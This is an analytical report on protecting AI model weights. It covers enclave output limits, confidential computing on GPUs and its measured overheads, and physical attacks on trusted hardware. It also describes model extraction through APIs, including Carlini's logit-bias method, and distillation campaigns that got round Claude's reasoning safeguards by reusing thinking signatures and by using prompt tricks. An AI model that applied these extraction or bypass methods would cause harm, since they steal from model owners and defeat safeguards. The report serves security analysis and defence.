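Engineers can keep the necessary outputs small. Many models write long reasoning before they answer, and the enclave can delete it and send only the answer. Researchers can analyse results inside the enclave and export only the averages. A powerful model could also write a short plan for an experiment for a weaker model outside to carry out. These methods suit a company that mainly uses its models for its own research, which is the main case the draft covers. The draft's isolated network has no public users, so it doesn't solve the problem of the 400 GB a day.

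Enclaves in different buildings are not allowed to connect directly over a network. Anything too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. The draft mentions a speculative solution: having couriers carry updates between sites once a day. It is still an open question whether long-distance connections could ever be safe enough to replace the couriers.

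Couriers also create a new route out, because a thief could exploit the enclave's ability to write its weights to a disk for transport. RAND's fifth level limits the data leaving an isolated network, including on disks and paper, to 50 GB a month, and requires several people to approve each removal. Each storage device must also be able to hold no more than a hundredth of the model. Fifty gigabytes a month is twelve times what the 5 per cent rule would allow for a one-terabyte model, so the protection depends heavily on the people who review each removal. RAND would exempt weights held in dedicated tamper-proof hardware, which is still a research goal.

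### Secrets too small to slow down

A limit on output protects a secret only if the secret is large. Some of the most valuable ideas in AI fit in about a thousand characters of code, which take less than a tenth of a second to send at 100 kilobits per second. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that an algorithmic secret can be a couple of lines of code.

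*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates the value of such ideas by the computing power they save. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months because of better algorithms. A bandwidth cap can't stop the ideas behind this progress from leaking through a conversation, a conference talk or a screen that a visitor can see.

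Limits on outgoing data protect small models less well than large ones. Qwen-1.8B takes up 3.6 GB, so it could be copied out in 48 minutes at 10 megabits per second, and a 50 GB monthly allowance would cover 13 copies. Some companies adapt a public model by training a small add-on. A thief can then download the public model and needs to steal only the add-on. RAND warns that limits on output may stop being practical if much smaller models acquire dangerous abilities.

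Encryption keys are even smaller. A 256-bit key would pass through a covert channel of 100 bits per second in under three seconds, and a thief who already has the encrypted weights needs only the key to read them. A company that relies on the size of its model to prevent theft therefore has to limit the movement of encrypted copies as well, or protect the key by some other means.

For algorithms, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing up the knowledge so that fewer people and computers hold a complete secret. The company is then relying on access controls again, and these hinder work more than they do with weights because researchers need to discuss their ideas to improve them. Thiergart thought that the extreme separation used in secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

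## Running a model on hardware someone else controls

Access lists, approvals and bandwidth caps protect a model only if its owner controls the machines that enforce them. Many owners rent their machines, and some send their models to run on customers' hardware. The accelerator normally computes on decrypted weights, so whoever controls the machine may be able to read them without being on the owner's access list.

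Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CloakLM* why a model is more exposed during inference than during training. A company usually trains a model on a few clusters that it manages closely, and the weights keep changing. After training, the weights stay the same through millions of requests and sit for long periods in accelerators in many rented data centres. Because the finished weights don't change, an attacker can steal them in parts at different times.

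### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption at rest protects files on a disk, and encryption in transit protects data crossing a network, so a technician who steals the disk or taps the cable gets only scrambled data. But the server decrypts the weights before running the model, and a cloud company can normally copy the whole memory of a virtual machine, the simulated computer a customer rents. It has legitimate reasons to do this, such as moving the virtual machine to another server without interrupting it.

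Protecting the weights at that point requires encryption in use. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) describes confidential computing as protecting data in use with trusted execution environments. These are protected areas of ordinary processors that prevent the host's operating system and administrator from reading the memory of programs running inside them. The processor calculates with unencrypted numbers but encrypts them whenever they leave the chip for main memory.

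### From a rented server to a running model

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine in this way. NVIDIA added similar protection for accelerators with its H100 chip, but this protection only works alongside TDX or SEV-SNP. NVIDIA has published few details, so in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the design by intercepting messages between the chip and its driver.

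The processor first isolates the virtual machine by creating a new encryption key and using it to encrypt everything the virtual machine writes to its private memory. The hypervisor, the program that divides a physical machine among customers, can still start and stop the virtual machine but can read its private memory only in encrypted form. As the software loads, the processor also measures it by computing a hash, a short number that would change if anyone altered the software.

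The accelerator starts up in a similar way, checking the signature on each piece of its firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip, before using it. The driver inside the virtual machine then agrees a secret with the accelerator, and the two derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic. The accelerator also restricts the host's access. Gu and colleagues tried to read all 4.2 million positions in the area through which a host normally manages an H100. With protection on, 99.78 per cent returned zero, but 1,042 still returned values, and NVIDIA has not documented what most such positions do.

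The next step is attestation, which establishes what the hardware is and what it is running. Every NVIDIA accelerator contains a unique key from the factory. The accelerator uses a second key, certified by the factory key, to sign a report containing up to 64 measurements of its firmware and settings. The verifier checks that the chain of certificates leads back to NVIDIA, that NVIDIA has revoked none of the certificates, and that the measurements match the expected values. The processor provides a similar signed report about the virtual machine.

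The virtual machine should receive the key to the weights only after both reports pass, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. The owner's key management system can make this decision as it would for the owner's own servers, but it relies on evidence from the hardware rather than the operator's assurances.

The virtual machine can now decrypt the weights, but it still has to get them to the accelerator, which cannot read the virtual machine's private memory. The driver therefore encrypts the weights again with one of the agreed keys and puts them in a shared buffer that the host can see. The accelerator fetches them, checks that nobody has changed them, and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory. A counter that changes with every transfer prevents the host from resending old data.

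### What the owner still has to trust

According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, the model's owner has to trust AMD, its firmware and the standard encryption methods it uses, and also has to trust whoever hosts the machine not to attack the hardware physically. Confidential computing therefore stops the host's administrators from reading the model, but people who can open the server might still be able to.

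Attestation shows which software the machine loaded, but not whether that software has flaws. If the serving software has a vulnerability like those in Triton, an attacker can take the weights from inside a virtual machine that passed every check. The amount of software the owner has to trust therefore matters, as Anderson argued in 1972. Intel's older system, SGX, can protect a single program, whereas TDX protects an entire virtual machine, so the owner must also trust its operating system. However, TDX is much easier to use, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel plans to drop SGX after its next generation of server processors.

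A valid report may also come from a different machine than the one the client is connected to. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the connections that clients make to attested machines. An attacker could pass on a genuine server's report while diverting the connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. An owner who sends a decryption key over such a connection could be sending it to the attacker.

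Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested NVIDIA's B300 system, in which eight accelerators share a fast internal network and a customer can rent some of them. The customer can check each accelerator, but a model that needs several of them also depends on a program on the host that routes traffic between them, and the customer cannot check that program.

Published accounts disagree about whether the accelerator's own memory is encrypted. Jain and colleagues write that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell systems control access to this memory but don't encrypt it, so the weights are there in readable form. Gu and colleagues say the same of the H100, a Hopper chip, and Yin and Wang say it of the B300, a Blackwell chip. But *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid,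 2026) both state that Blackwell introduced memory encryption. Neither study tested the claim. Chrapek and colleagues could not rent a suitable Blackwell chip, and Asad and Grunseid measured only speed. An owner would be wise to assume that the memory is unencrypted. To read it directly, an attacker would have to open the chip package and probe it, which could easily destroy the chip, but NVIDIA's protection does not cover such attacks.

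### Measured slowdowns

Confidential computing is useful to a commercial service only if it doesn't slow the model down too much. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran two language models on a rented H100 with and without this protection. They report gaps in total output of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent, but they divide the difference by the slower, protected speed. As a share of the unprotected speed, which the table uses for all figures, the losses are 15 and 17.5 per cent.

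| Study | Accelerator | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 1–3% when tuned, 30–40% with standard software |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 15–17.5% |
| NVIDIA | B300 | 1.0–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | 1.1–59%, depending on the work |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4–8% |

The calculations themselves hardly slow down. Yin and Wang found that a B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed. The slowdown comes from traffic between the virtual machine and the accelerator, where each message must be encrypted and adds a fixed delay. A workload that sends many small messages therefore slows down far more than one that sends a few large ones. *EnclaveX* (2026) and Chrapek and colleagues both found that the slowdown shrinks when the accelerator processes more requests at once, because the requests share the fixed delay.

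The slowdown from protection therefore depends heavily on the software. Asad and Grunseid imitated one step of a language model with 181 separate commands to the accelerator, and the step took 2.4 times as long with protection on. When they recorded all the commands in advance and sent them as one, it took only 4 per cent longer. Yin and Wang found that vLLM normally saves time by copying data while it prepares the next step. With protection on, the copies have to wait for one another, so this method slows vLLM down. Changing one setting raised the protected output from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second, compared with 4,522 without protection.

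The loss also depends on the workload. Yin and Wang's smallest loss, 1.1 per cent, came from a service that received requests at a low, steady rate, which left the link idle most of the time. Busy mixture-of-experts models lost about 25 to 28 per cent. The largest loss, about 59 per cent, came from a model that answered one request at a time and drafted several tokens ahead before checking them. Faster accelerators can increase the percentage lost, because they shorten the calculation but not the wait for the link. The same software lost about 10 per cent on a cheaper Blackwell card and about 26 per cent on the B300.

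NVIDIA sells the hardware and tested a version of the serving software with several corrections for protected use, so its figures show what a well-prepared customer can achieve. Yin and Wang work for Phala, which develops the platform they used, and most of their figures come from single runs. Wang and colleagues didn't investigate the cause of their slowdown.

A service that needs 1,000 accelerators without protection would need about 1,020 if protection reduced their speed by 2 per cent, and nearly 1,180 if it reduced their speed by 15 per cent. Jain and colleagues say most inference runs without confidential computing because of the slowdown, which they put at 10 to 20 per cent. The newer results suggest that a company with good engineers can avoid most of that slowdown.

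### Neighbours and hostile hosts

In the cloud, a model may share a server or even an accelerator with other customers' programs. *PAGE404* (2026) tested an NVIDIA system that moves data automatically between the processor's memory and the accelerator's. NVIDIA lets the operator divide the accelerator into separate partitions, but an attacker in one partition could detect the effects of data movement in another and use them to identify, with 94 per cent accuracy, which of ten programs was running there.

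Recognising a program is much easier than reading its weights. *PAGE404* also demonstrates a covert channel between two partitions, which could carry 15,500 bits a second with errors in about 5 per cent of them. Both ends have to cooperate, so the attacker would already need a program inside the victim's partition. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take more than 16 years to send, though an encryption key would take only a fraction of a second.

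XCA's *Mior* (September 2026) describes an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that a hostile host can carry out without physical access. When an AMD server starts, a small security processor sets up a table that records which virtual machine owns each part of memory. The attack redirects that processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The start-up checks pass even though the real table is never ready, and the hypervisor can then read and change protected memory or forge attestation reports.

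An administrator at a cloud company could carry out this attack without touching the server, and it defeats the protection that the customer is paying for. Gu and colleagues list many earlier flaws in AMD's and Intel's systems and note that they require prompt firmware updates. The model's owner depends on the hardware maker to issue those updates quickly and on the cloud company to apply them.

### Signals from the link and the chip

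Without confidential computing, the weights cross the link between the server and the accelerator in readable form. Jain and colleagues describe Hermes, an earlier attack in which a device attached to this link recorded the traffic and rebuilt a neural network exactly. The attack worked because serving software sends the layers in sequence and puts each in one large block of memory. The traffic includes the memory addresses, so an observer can see where one layer ends and the next begins.

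Encrypting the link hides the weights from such a device, but the device can still see how much data passes and when. Gu and colleagues found that large transfers to the H100 took noticeably longer than small ones, so timing could reveal a transfer's size. The H100 also encrypted the contents of its commands but left most of their metadata readable, so a host could follow the sequence of commands and might be able to reorder or repeat some of them. These leaks reveal what the machine is doing but don't directly expose the weights.

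Power and electromagnetic side channels can reveal a model's weights. A chip's power use and the faint radio signals it gives off vary slightly with the numbers it processes. An attacker records these variations over many runs, predicts the signal that each candidate value for a weight would produce, and keeps the value that fits best, then repeats this for the next weight. Researchers have extracted parts of models this way from small chips and GPUs.

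*Kraken* (2026) made such attacks on GPUs more efficient and detected leakage from a language model at a distance from an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. This shows that a signal exists, but copying billions of weights from a rack of machines that all emit signals at once would be much harder. The small add-ons that some companies train for public models are a more realistic target, as *Kraken* points out.

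### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

The equipment needed to attack a protected server's memory has become much cheaper, so defenders can no longer argue that such attacks require a laboratory. Earlier research put the cost of equipment for spying on the memory connection at about $170,000. In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built a device for less than 50 euros that extracted protected data from servers, in an attack they called Battering RAM. A few weeks later, in October, another group disclosed TEE.fail, which works on the newer DDR5 memory, according to The Hacker News (2025).

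Both attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. They exploit a shortcut in the encryption. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, encrypting the same data at the same memory address with the same key always produces the same result. An observer can't read the data but can tell when a value reappears at an address.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used this to steal the key an Intel processor uses to prove it is genuine. To make a signature, the processor fills a table with intermediate values, then looks some of them up in an order that depends on the key. The researchers recorded the encrypted table and watched which entries the processor fetched. By matching the two, they recovered the key a few bits at a time from a single signature. Their equipment, most of it second-hand, cost less than $1,000.

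With that key they could sign false reports that identified any machine as a genuine protected one. They also passed NVIDIA's check while running a language model with no protection, by presenting an attestation from an NVIDIA accelerator in a different computer as their own. A model owner who relied on these reports would have sent the decryption key to the attackers, even though the file's encryption was intact and every check had succeeded.

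*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., September 2026) describes a board with $159 worth of parts that makes the server lose data it has just written. The board corrupts a write command so that the memory module discards it, then suppresses the warning that the module sends back. The processor later reads the old contents as if they were new, because they still decrypt correctly and it has no way to check their age.

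On Intel's TDX, this is enough to take over the tables that record which memory belongs to whom. In the default configuration, the attackers could then scramble the settings of somebody else's virtual machine. Each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of switching on debug mode, which lets the host read the virtual machine's memory. They then restored the original settings, and the victim kept running with its attestation unchanged. TDX has a stricter configuration that prevents this, but even there the attackers could give their own virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one.

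According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, Intel and AMD say their products don't cover such attacks because they need physical access. That is consistent with their documentation, but less reassuring for a customer who bought confidential computing to avoid having to trust the cloud company. Installing DDRop takes one short visit, and the rest of the attack happens in software. A technician or contractor could make that visit, somebody could fit the board before delivery, or a government could order the cloud company to install it.

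The faults are in the hardware, so a software update won't remove them. Intel has said it cannot change the memory encryption of its current processors with an update. Some services have responded by checking that a machine is in a known secure data centre, or by accepting only particular processors whose location they trust. *TEE Anchor* also notes that well-guarded data centres are harder to attack. These measures are sensible, but the model's owner is then relying on another company's physical security, as it would without the special hardware.

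### Hiding the weights by shuffling them

Jain and colleagues propose CloakLM, a defence that leaves the weights readable in the accelerator's memory but scatters them. Serving software normally stores a model in long, continuous stretches of memory, so a thief who copies the raw memory can easily work out where each part of the model belongs. CloakLM breaks up this order in three ways.

CloakLM loads the layers in a random order, which confuses anyone watching the link. It then spreads each layer over randomly chosen 2-megabyte pages of the accelerator's memory, and can reshuffle them from time to time. The serving software keeps a map of the pages, so it can use the model as if nothing had moved. CloakLM also fills the link's idle capacity with meaningless traffic, which slows down a thief who tries to copy memory through it.

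The tests used accelerators with 46 GB of memory and models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Over 90 per cent of the model's memory was contiguous on an ordinary system, compared with less than 3 per cent with CloakLM. Jain and colleagues then attacked their own system with TunnelS, an earlier method of copying an accelerator's memory through the idle link. They rebuilt up to 11 GB of a model in about eight hours without the defence, but couldn't rebuild even 64 MB in the same time with it.

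The attacker in this test tried different page orders, looking for one that made the model give a known correct answer. This failed, as expected, because a 64 MB piece fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways. But a real thief would not need to try every order. Each page still contains about a million readable weights at 16 bits each, and pages from the same layer may share statistical features. If the owner had adapted a public model, a thief could compare each stolen page with the public version and find where it belongs. Jain and colleagues did not test attacks like these, so their results show only that the defence stops a simple attacker.

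The defence was also tested against Hermes, but with simulated traffic and no device attached to the link. Shuffling reduced the accuracy of the rebuilt network, a small image classifier with two possible answers, from about 0.9 to about 0.5, no better than guessing. Adding meaningless traffic was less effective. It raised the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to just over eight minutes, a delay that would make little difference to an intruder with access for a whole night.

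CloakLM adds little overhead. Shuffling takes about 1.5 seconds per accelerator and did not measurably slow answers when the system shuffled rarely enough. The extra traffic adds about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte. The defence needs no special hardware, so it can run on accelerators that don't support confidential computing.

CloakLM's main limit is that it assumes the operating system, hypervisor and drivers of the machine serving the model can be trusted, because anyone who controls them can read the map of the pages. It therefore doesn't protect an owner against a cloud company that runs the hypervisor and wants the weights. Jain and colleagues describe the aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy" and accept that someone with unrestricted physical control can always recover data at some level. CloakLM makes most sense as an addition to confidential computing, where it would hinder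 someone who managed to read the accelerator's unencrypted memory.

### When the customer owns the machine

A hospital or bank that can't let its data leave the building may want to run the model on its own server. The model's owner can send the model in encrypted form and release the key only to attested hardware. But the customer operates the server, has unsupervised physical access to it for years, and might try to steal the model. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks by a machine's operator from the threats their hardware is designed to resist.

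Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain networks, some of which let anybody join with a machine that passes attestation. These networks used trusted hardware so that nobody had to trust the operators, but the hardware's makers assume that the operator is trustworthy. Checking the machine's location doesn't help a model owner much either if the machine is supposed to be on the customer's premises.

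Attested hardware is still worth having on a customer's premises. It stops an ordinary employee from copying the weights to a portable drive, and it would have made it much harder for a customer's employee to leak Mistral's model. If the customer is determined to copy the model, the owner depends on contracts, inspections and a careful choice of customers. The owner can also keep its best model on its own servers and send customers a different one.

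A phone's owner has even more control over the host. The app has to work for a stranger who can take the phone apart, run altered software on it and try to extract the model as often as they like. If the app contains an encrypted model, it must also contain the key or be able to fetch it. The owner can wait until the app has decrypted the model, then copy it from memory.

In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), Zhichuang Sun and colleagues measured how well apps protected their models from extraction. They searched 46,753 popular apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that used machine learning. In 41 per cent of these, the model had no protection, so anyone could copy it from the app's files. Among apps that did protect their models, simple methods of inspecting the running app recovered models from 66 per cent. If that rate held for all the protected apps, models could be extracted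 from about four in five of the apps that used machine learning.

Those figures are now dated, because they describe small models for tasks such as recognising faces and reading bank cards, and developers have since moved to other formats and much larger models. But the success rate was high because an app that works offline has to decrypt its model on the user's phone, and that is still true. Phones also have trusted execution environments, but Mo and colleagues list the limited resources of these environments as an obstacle to machine learning. A developer should expect that a determined user can extract an offline model, and should keep anything that must stay secret on a server.

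### Computing on encrypted data

In principle, a host could run a model without reading its weights. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers to produce an encrypted result that only the key holder can read. The owner could then run a model on a hostile machine without trusting its maker, its administrators or anyone with physical access to it.

The overhead is still prohibitive for large models. Chrapek and colleagues put the increase in computing time and data size at up to 10,000 times, and cite systems that need minutes to recognise a single handwritten digit. At that rate, an answer that now takes ten seconds would take about 28 hours, and a terabyte of weights would grow to ten petabytes. The figure is an upper limit from older work on small image models, so newer methods may do better. But even a method a hundred times faster would take about 17 minutes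 to produce the same answer. Multiparty computation, which divides the calculation among several computers so that none sees all the data, has similar practical problems.

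## Copying a model through permitted queries

Anyone who can query a model can save its answers and try to build a copy from them without breaking into the host. Even computing entirely on encrypted weights would not prevent this, because customers would still need readable answers. Whether securing the host is enough depends on how close a copy the attacker needs.

### Three kinds of copy

Exact recovery means using a model's answers to work out all of its weights, or to find other weights that give the same answer to every input. Such equivalent weights exist because, for example, swapping two units in a layer, together with their connections, changes the stored weights without changing any answers. Partial recovery yields some of the weights or a fact about them, such as the width of a layer. Functional imitation yields a new model, with its own weights, that behaves like the original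 on the tasks the copier cares about.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) distinguish between attackers who seek fidelity, trying to match the original model on every input, and those who seek accuracy, trying only to match its performance in some area. A model trained to imitate another model's answers to programming questions might do nearly as well on ordinary programming questions but answer medical questions quite differently.

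A thief who copies a weights file gets the whole model. By that standard, exact recovery is theft of the model and partial recovery is theft of part of it. Functional imitation is not theft by that standard, because the imitator has to train a model and ends up with different weights, but the owner may lose just as many customers as they would from a theft.

### Solving for a small model

Extraction attacks on commercial services date back to *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Amazon, Google and others had begun to let customers upload data, train a model on it and get predictions through an API. Most of these services returned a probability with each prediction, which made the models easy to copy.

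The simplest case is logistic regression, a model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant β, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Rearranging this gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β.

The attacker chose the inputs x and received p, so the only unknowns are the d weights and β. Each query therefore gives one linear equation, and d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for everything. Take a model with two inputs:

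| Input | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | β = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.018 | −4 | w₂ = −3 |

Three ordinary predictions are enough to recover the whole model if the queries are independent of one another. The queries (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), which are not independent, would reveal only β and the sum of the two weights.

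Tramèr and colleagues tried copying models through queries to Amazon's machine learning service, using models they had trained in their own accounts in place of a victim's. They copied one model with 650 queries in 70 seconds and another with 1,485 queries in about two and a half minutes. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At Google's minimum price for predictions at the time, 50 cents per thousand, the larger attack would have cost less than a dollar.

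Decision trees reach a prediction through a series of simple tests and don't produce equations of this kind. But the confidence value often identifies the path an input took through the tree, so an attacker can vary the input and see when the path changes. This worked on BigML, another prediction service, with 1,150 queries for one tree and 4,013 for another.

Returning only the prediction, without a probability, makes a model harder to copy but does not prevent copying. Tramèr and colleagues could still match several types of model on more than 99 per cent of possible inputs, though they needed up to 100 times as many queries as when probabilities were returned. Small models can therefore be copied through permitted queries even when the service withholds probabilities.

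### Recovering a layer of a large model

A language model is much harder to reconstruct from its answers than the neural networks targeted in earlier attacks. Its inputs are tokens, so an attacker can't change one very slightly and measure the effect, as some of those attacks did. The model's calculation also includes steps that those attacks couldn't handle, and the API reports results with limited precision. Carlini and colleagues started with the last layer, at the output, whereas earlier attacks had started from the input and worked forwards.

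Just before it chooses a token, the model has condensed the text so far into a list of h numbers, called the hidden state. It multiplies this list by a matrix W, which has a row for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary. The result is a score, or logit, for every token:

z = W·g(p)

Here p is the prompt and g(p) is the hidden state. The model then converts the scores into probabilities. In the largest of Meta's original LLaMA models, h was 8,192 and l was 32,000.

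The model is vulnerable because it computes all l scores from only h numbers. If a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, each answer is a list of five scores that mixes the same two columns of W. Once an attacker has two independent answers, every later answer is a mixture of those two. An attacker can therefore find h by querying until new answers are only mixtures of earlier ones, then counting the independent answers.

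Real scores contain rounding errors, so no answer is an exact mixture of earlier ones. Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which separates a set of answers into independent directions and measures the strength of each. The strengths drop sharply where the real directions end and the rounding errors begin. On the open model Pythia-1.4B, the drop came at about the 2,048th direction, which matches the model's hidden state of 2,048 numbers. For GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

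The same calculation also yields the last layer, W, but only in the form W·G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. An attacker can't determine G from the answers, because the model would give exactly the same answers if W·G replaced W and the hidden state changed to compensate.

Commercial APIs did not return all the scores. OpenAI's returned the logarithms of the probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a number to a token's score to make the model use that token more or less often. Together, these two features were enough. The attacker adds a large bias B to four tokens, which pushes them into the top five alongside the token R that would have won anyway. Each logarithm y is the token's score minus a term that is the same for all tokens, so the term disappears when the attacker subtracts one logarithm from another:

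zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Each later query adds four more tokens until the queries have covered the whole vocabulary. OpenAI permitted the attack and confirmed that the widths were right.

| OpenAI model | Width h | Cost of finding h | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | undisclosed | $200 | about $2,000 (estimate) |
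| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | undisclosed | $800 | about $8,000 (estimate) |

Carlini and colleagues chose not to recover the last layer of the GPT-3.5 models so that those weights would stay secure, and they deleted the data they had obtained from the other models. The attacks were cheap but conspicuous, since recovering ada's last layer took up to 20 million queries.

The last layer is also a small part of a large model. In a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters it would have about 131 million weights, or 1.9 per cent of the total, and in the version with 65 billion about 0.4 per cent. The model's width is probably more useful to a competitor than the layer's weights, because it gives a clue to the model's total size.

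OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. One option was to forbid requests that use both the bias and the probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Removing the probabilities altogether would not stop the attack as long as the bias remains, because an attacker can raise a token's bias little by little until the model outputs that token, and the amount needed reveals the token's score. Replacing the bias with a list of forbidden tokens would block the attack, but some customers used the bias for legitimate work, such as keeping a model's output in a fixed format.

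The main obstacle to recovering the remaining layers is working backwards from the model's answers through many layers of non-linear calculation. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to get past the last layer. They did suggest that rounded weights might help an attacker, since very few choices of G would turn the recovered matrix into one made only of permitted values. Finding the right G is very hard in general, but might not be in every case. Collecting enough answers would be a smaller obstacle. A trillion weights at four bits each contain four trillion bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. The attacker would therefore need at least 240 billion tokens, and in practice far more because most tokens are predictable. A large service might produce that many in a few days.

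### Training on the answers

A competitor who only wants similar abilities can avoid this mathematics. In distillation, the copier sends many prompts to a "teacher" model, saves the answers, and trains a "student" model to produce them. If the teacher answered prompt x with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the student to reduce

−Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where q is the probability that the student gives to each of the teacher's tokens. This is the same method developers use to train a model on answers written by people. It needs only text, so the changes that OpenAI and Google made to their APIs don't prevent it.

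The most valuable text for copying a model is the reasoning that many models write before they answer. The answer to a mathematics problem gives the student model one result, while several pages of reasoning also show how to reach it. Companies therefore try to hide the raw reasoning from users, and copiers try to obtain it.

Anthropic's September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* describes several ways of copying a model through permitted queries. Operators whom Anthropic links to the Chinese company Alibaba added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning as part of the answer. Another company tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

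The Chinese companies Moonshot AI and DeepSeek got round a more technical safeguard. Claude's API sent users a reference, called a thinking signature, to the raw reasoning so that the service could look it up later in the conversation. Anthropic says the two companies saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. This was close to a conventional access-control failure. The signature worked like one of the tickets described in the 1970s, and the service accepted it in a session where its holder had no good reason to use it. Security engineers can correct such a flaw because the users had permission to read Claude's answers but not its raw reasoning.

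### The accusations of September 2026

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), an advisory they issued together, the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also allege that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. According to the agencies, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data.

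The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models it says DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025. This inconsistency is a reason not to rely on every entry in the agencies' lists, though it doesn't disprove the accusation.

Anthropic published its own figures in the same month. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. It says the reasoning collected went into three versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. It attributes 23 million exchanges over the same months to Moonshot and 12.1 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek. It also accuses Z.AI (called Zhipu in China), Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. By comparison, Google had earlier cited an attack on Gemini involving 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.

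Anthropic says that Moonshot also used some of this traffic to serve its own customers, passing nearly 300,000 of their requests to Claude in ten days and presenting the answers as Kimi's. 林 (2026) points out in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that this differs from distillation, because a company that passes on requests needs the other model every time, whereas a trained student model can answer alone. Anthropic could stop the relaying by cutting off access, but that would not remove what a student model has already learned.

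Anthropic bases its claims on its own logs, and it competes with the companies it accuses. It says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. The size of the campaigns is therefore better documented than their effect. A company that collects 151 million answers presumably finds them useful, but that doesn't show how much of its model's ability came from them.

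Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request for comment sent outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Commerce Ministry had already said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis". Alibaba, which Anthropic had accused of distillation in June, had not replied to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

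### Is it theft?

American officials have encouraged the comparison with theft. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House claimed in April that these campaigns let foreign companies appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic argues that distillation spares rivals the expense of research and training and amounts to a subsidy from American investors.

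The Chinese side replies that distillation is a normal technique and that the Americans want to protect a monopoly. Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, who accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic named three months later. Distillation is indeed a normal technique. The American agencies' own advisory calls it legitimate and useful, and Anthropic's head of threat research told Bloomberg that the company has improved its models by distilling them.

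Anthropic's position is also awkward because music publishers are suing it for allegedly copying song lyrics to train Claude without a licence. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* describes the lawsuits and Anthropic's fair use defence. Both disputes are about training a model on material whose owner objects, but the publishers rely on copyright, while Anthropic's complaint against Alibaba is mainly about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service.

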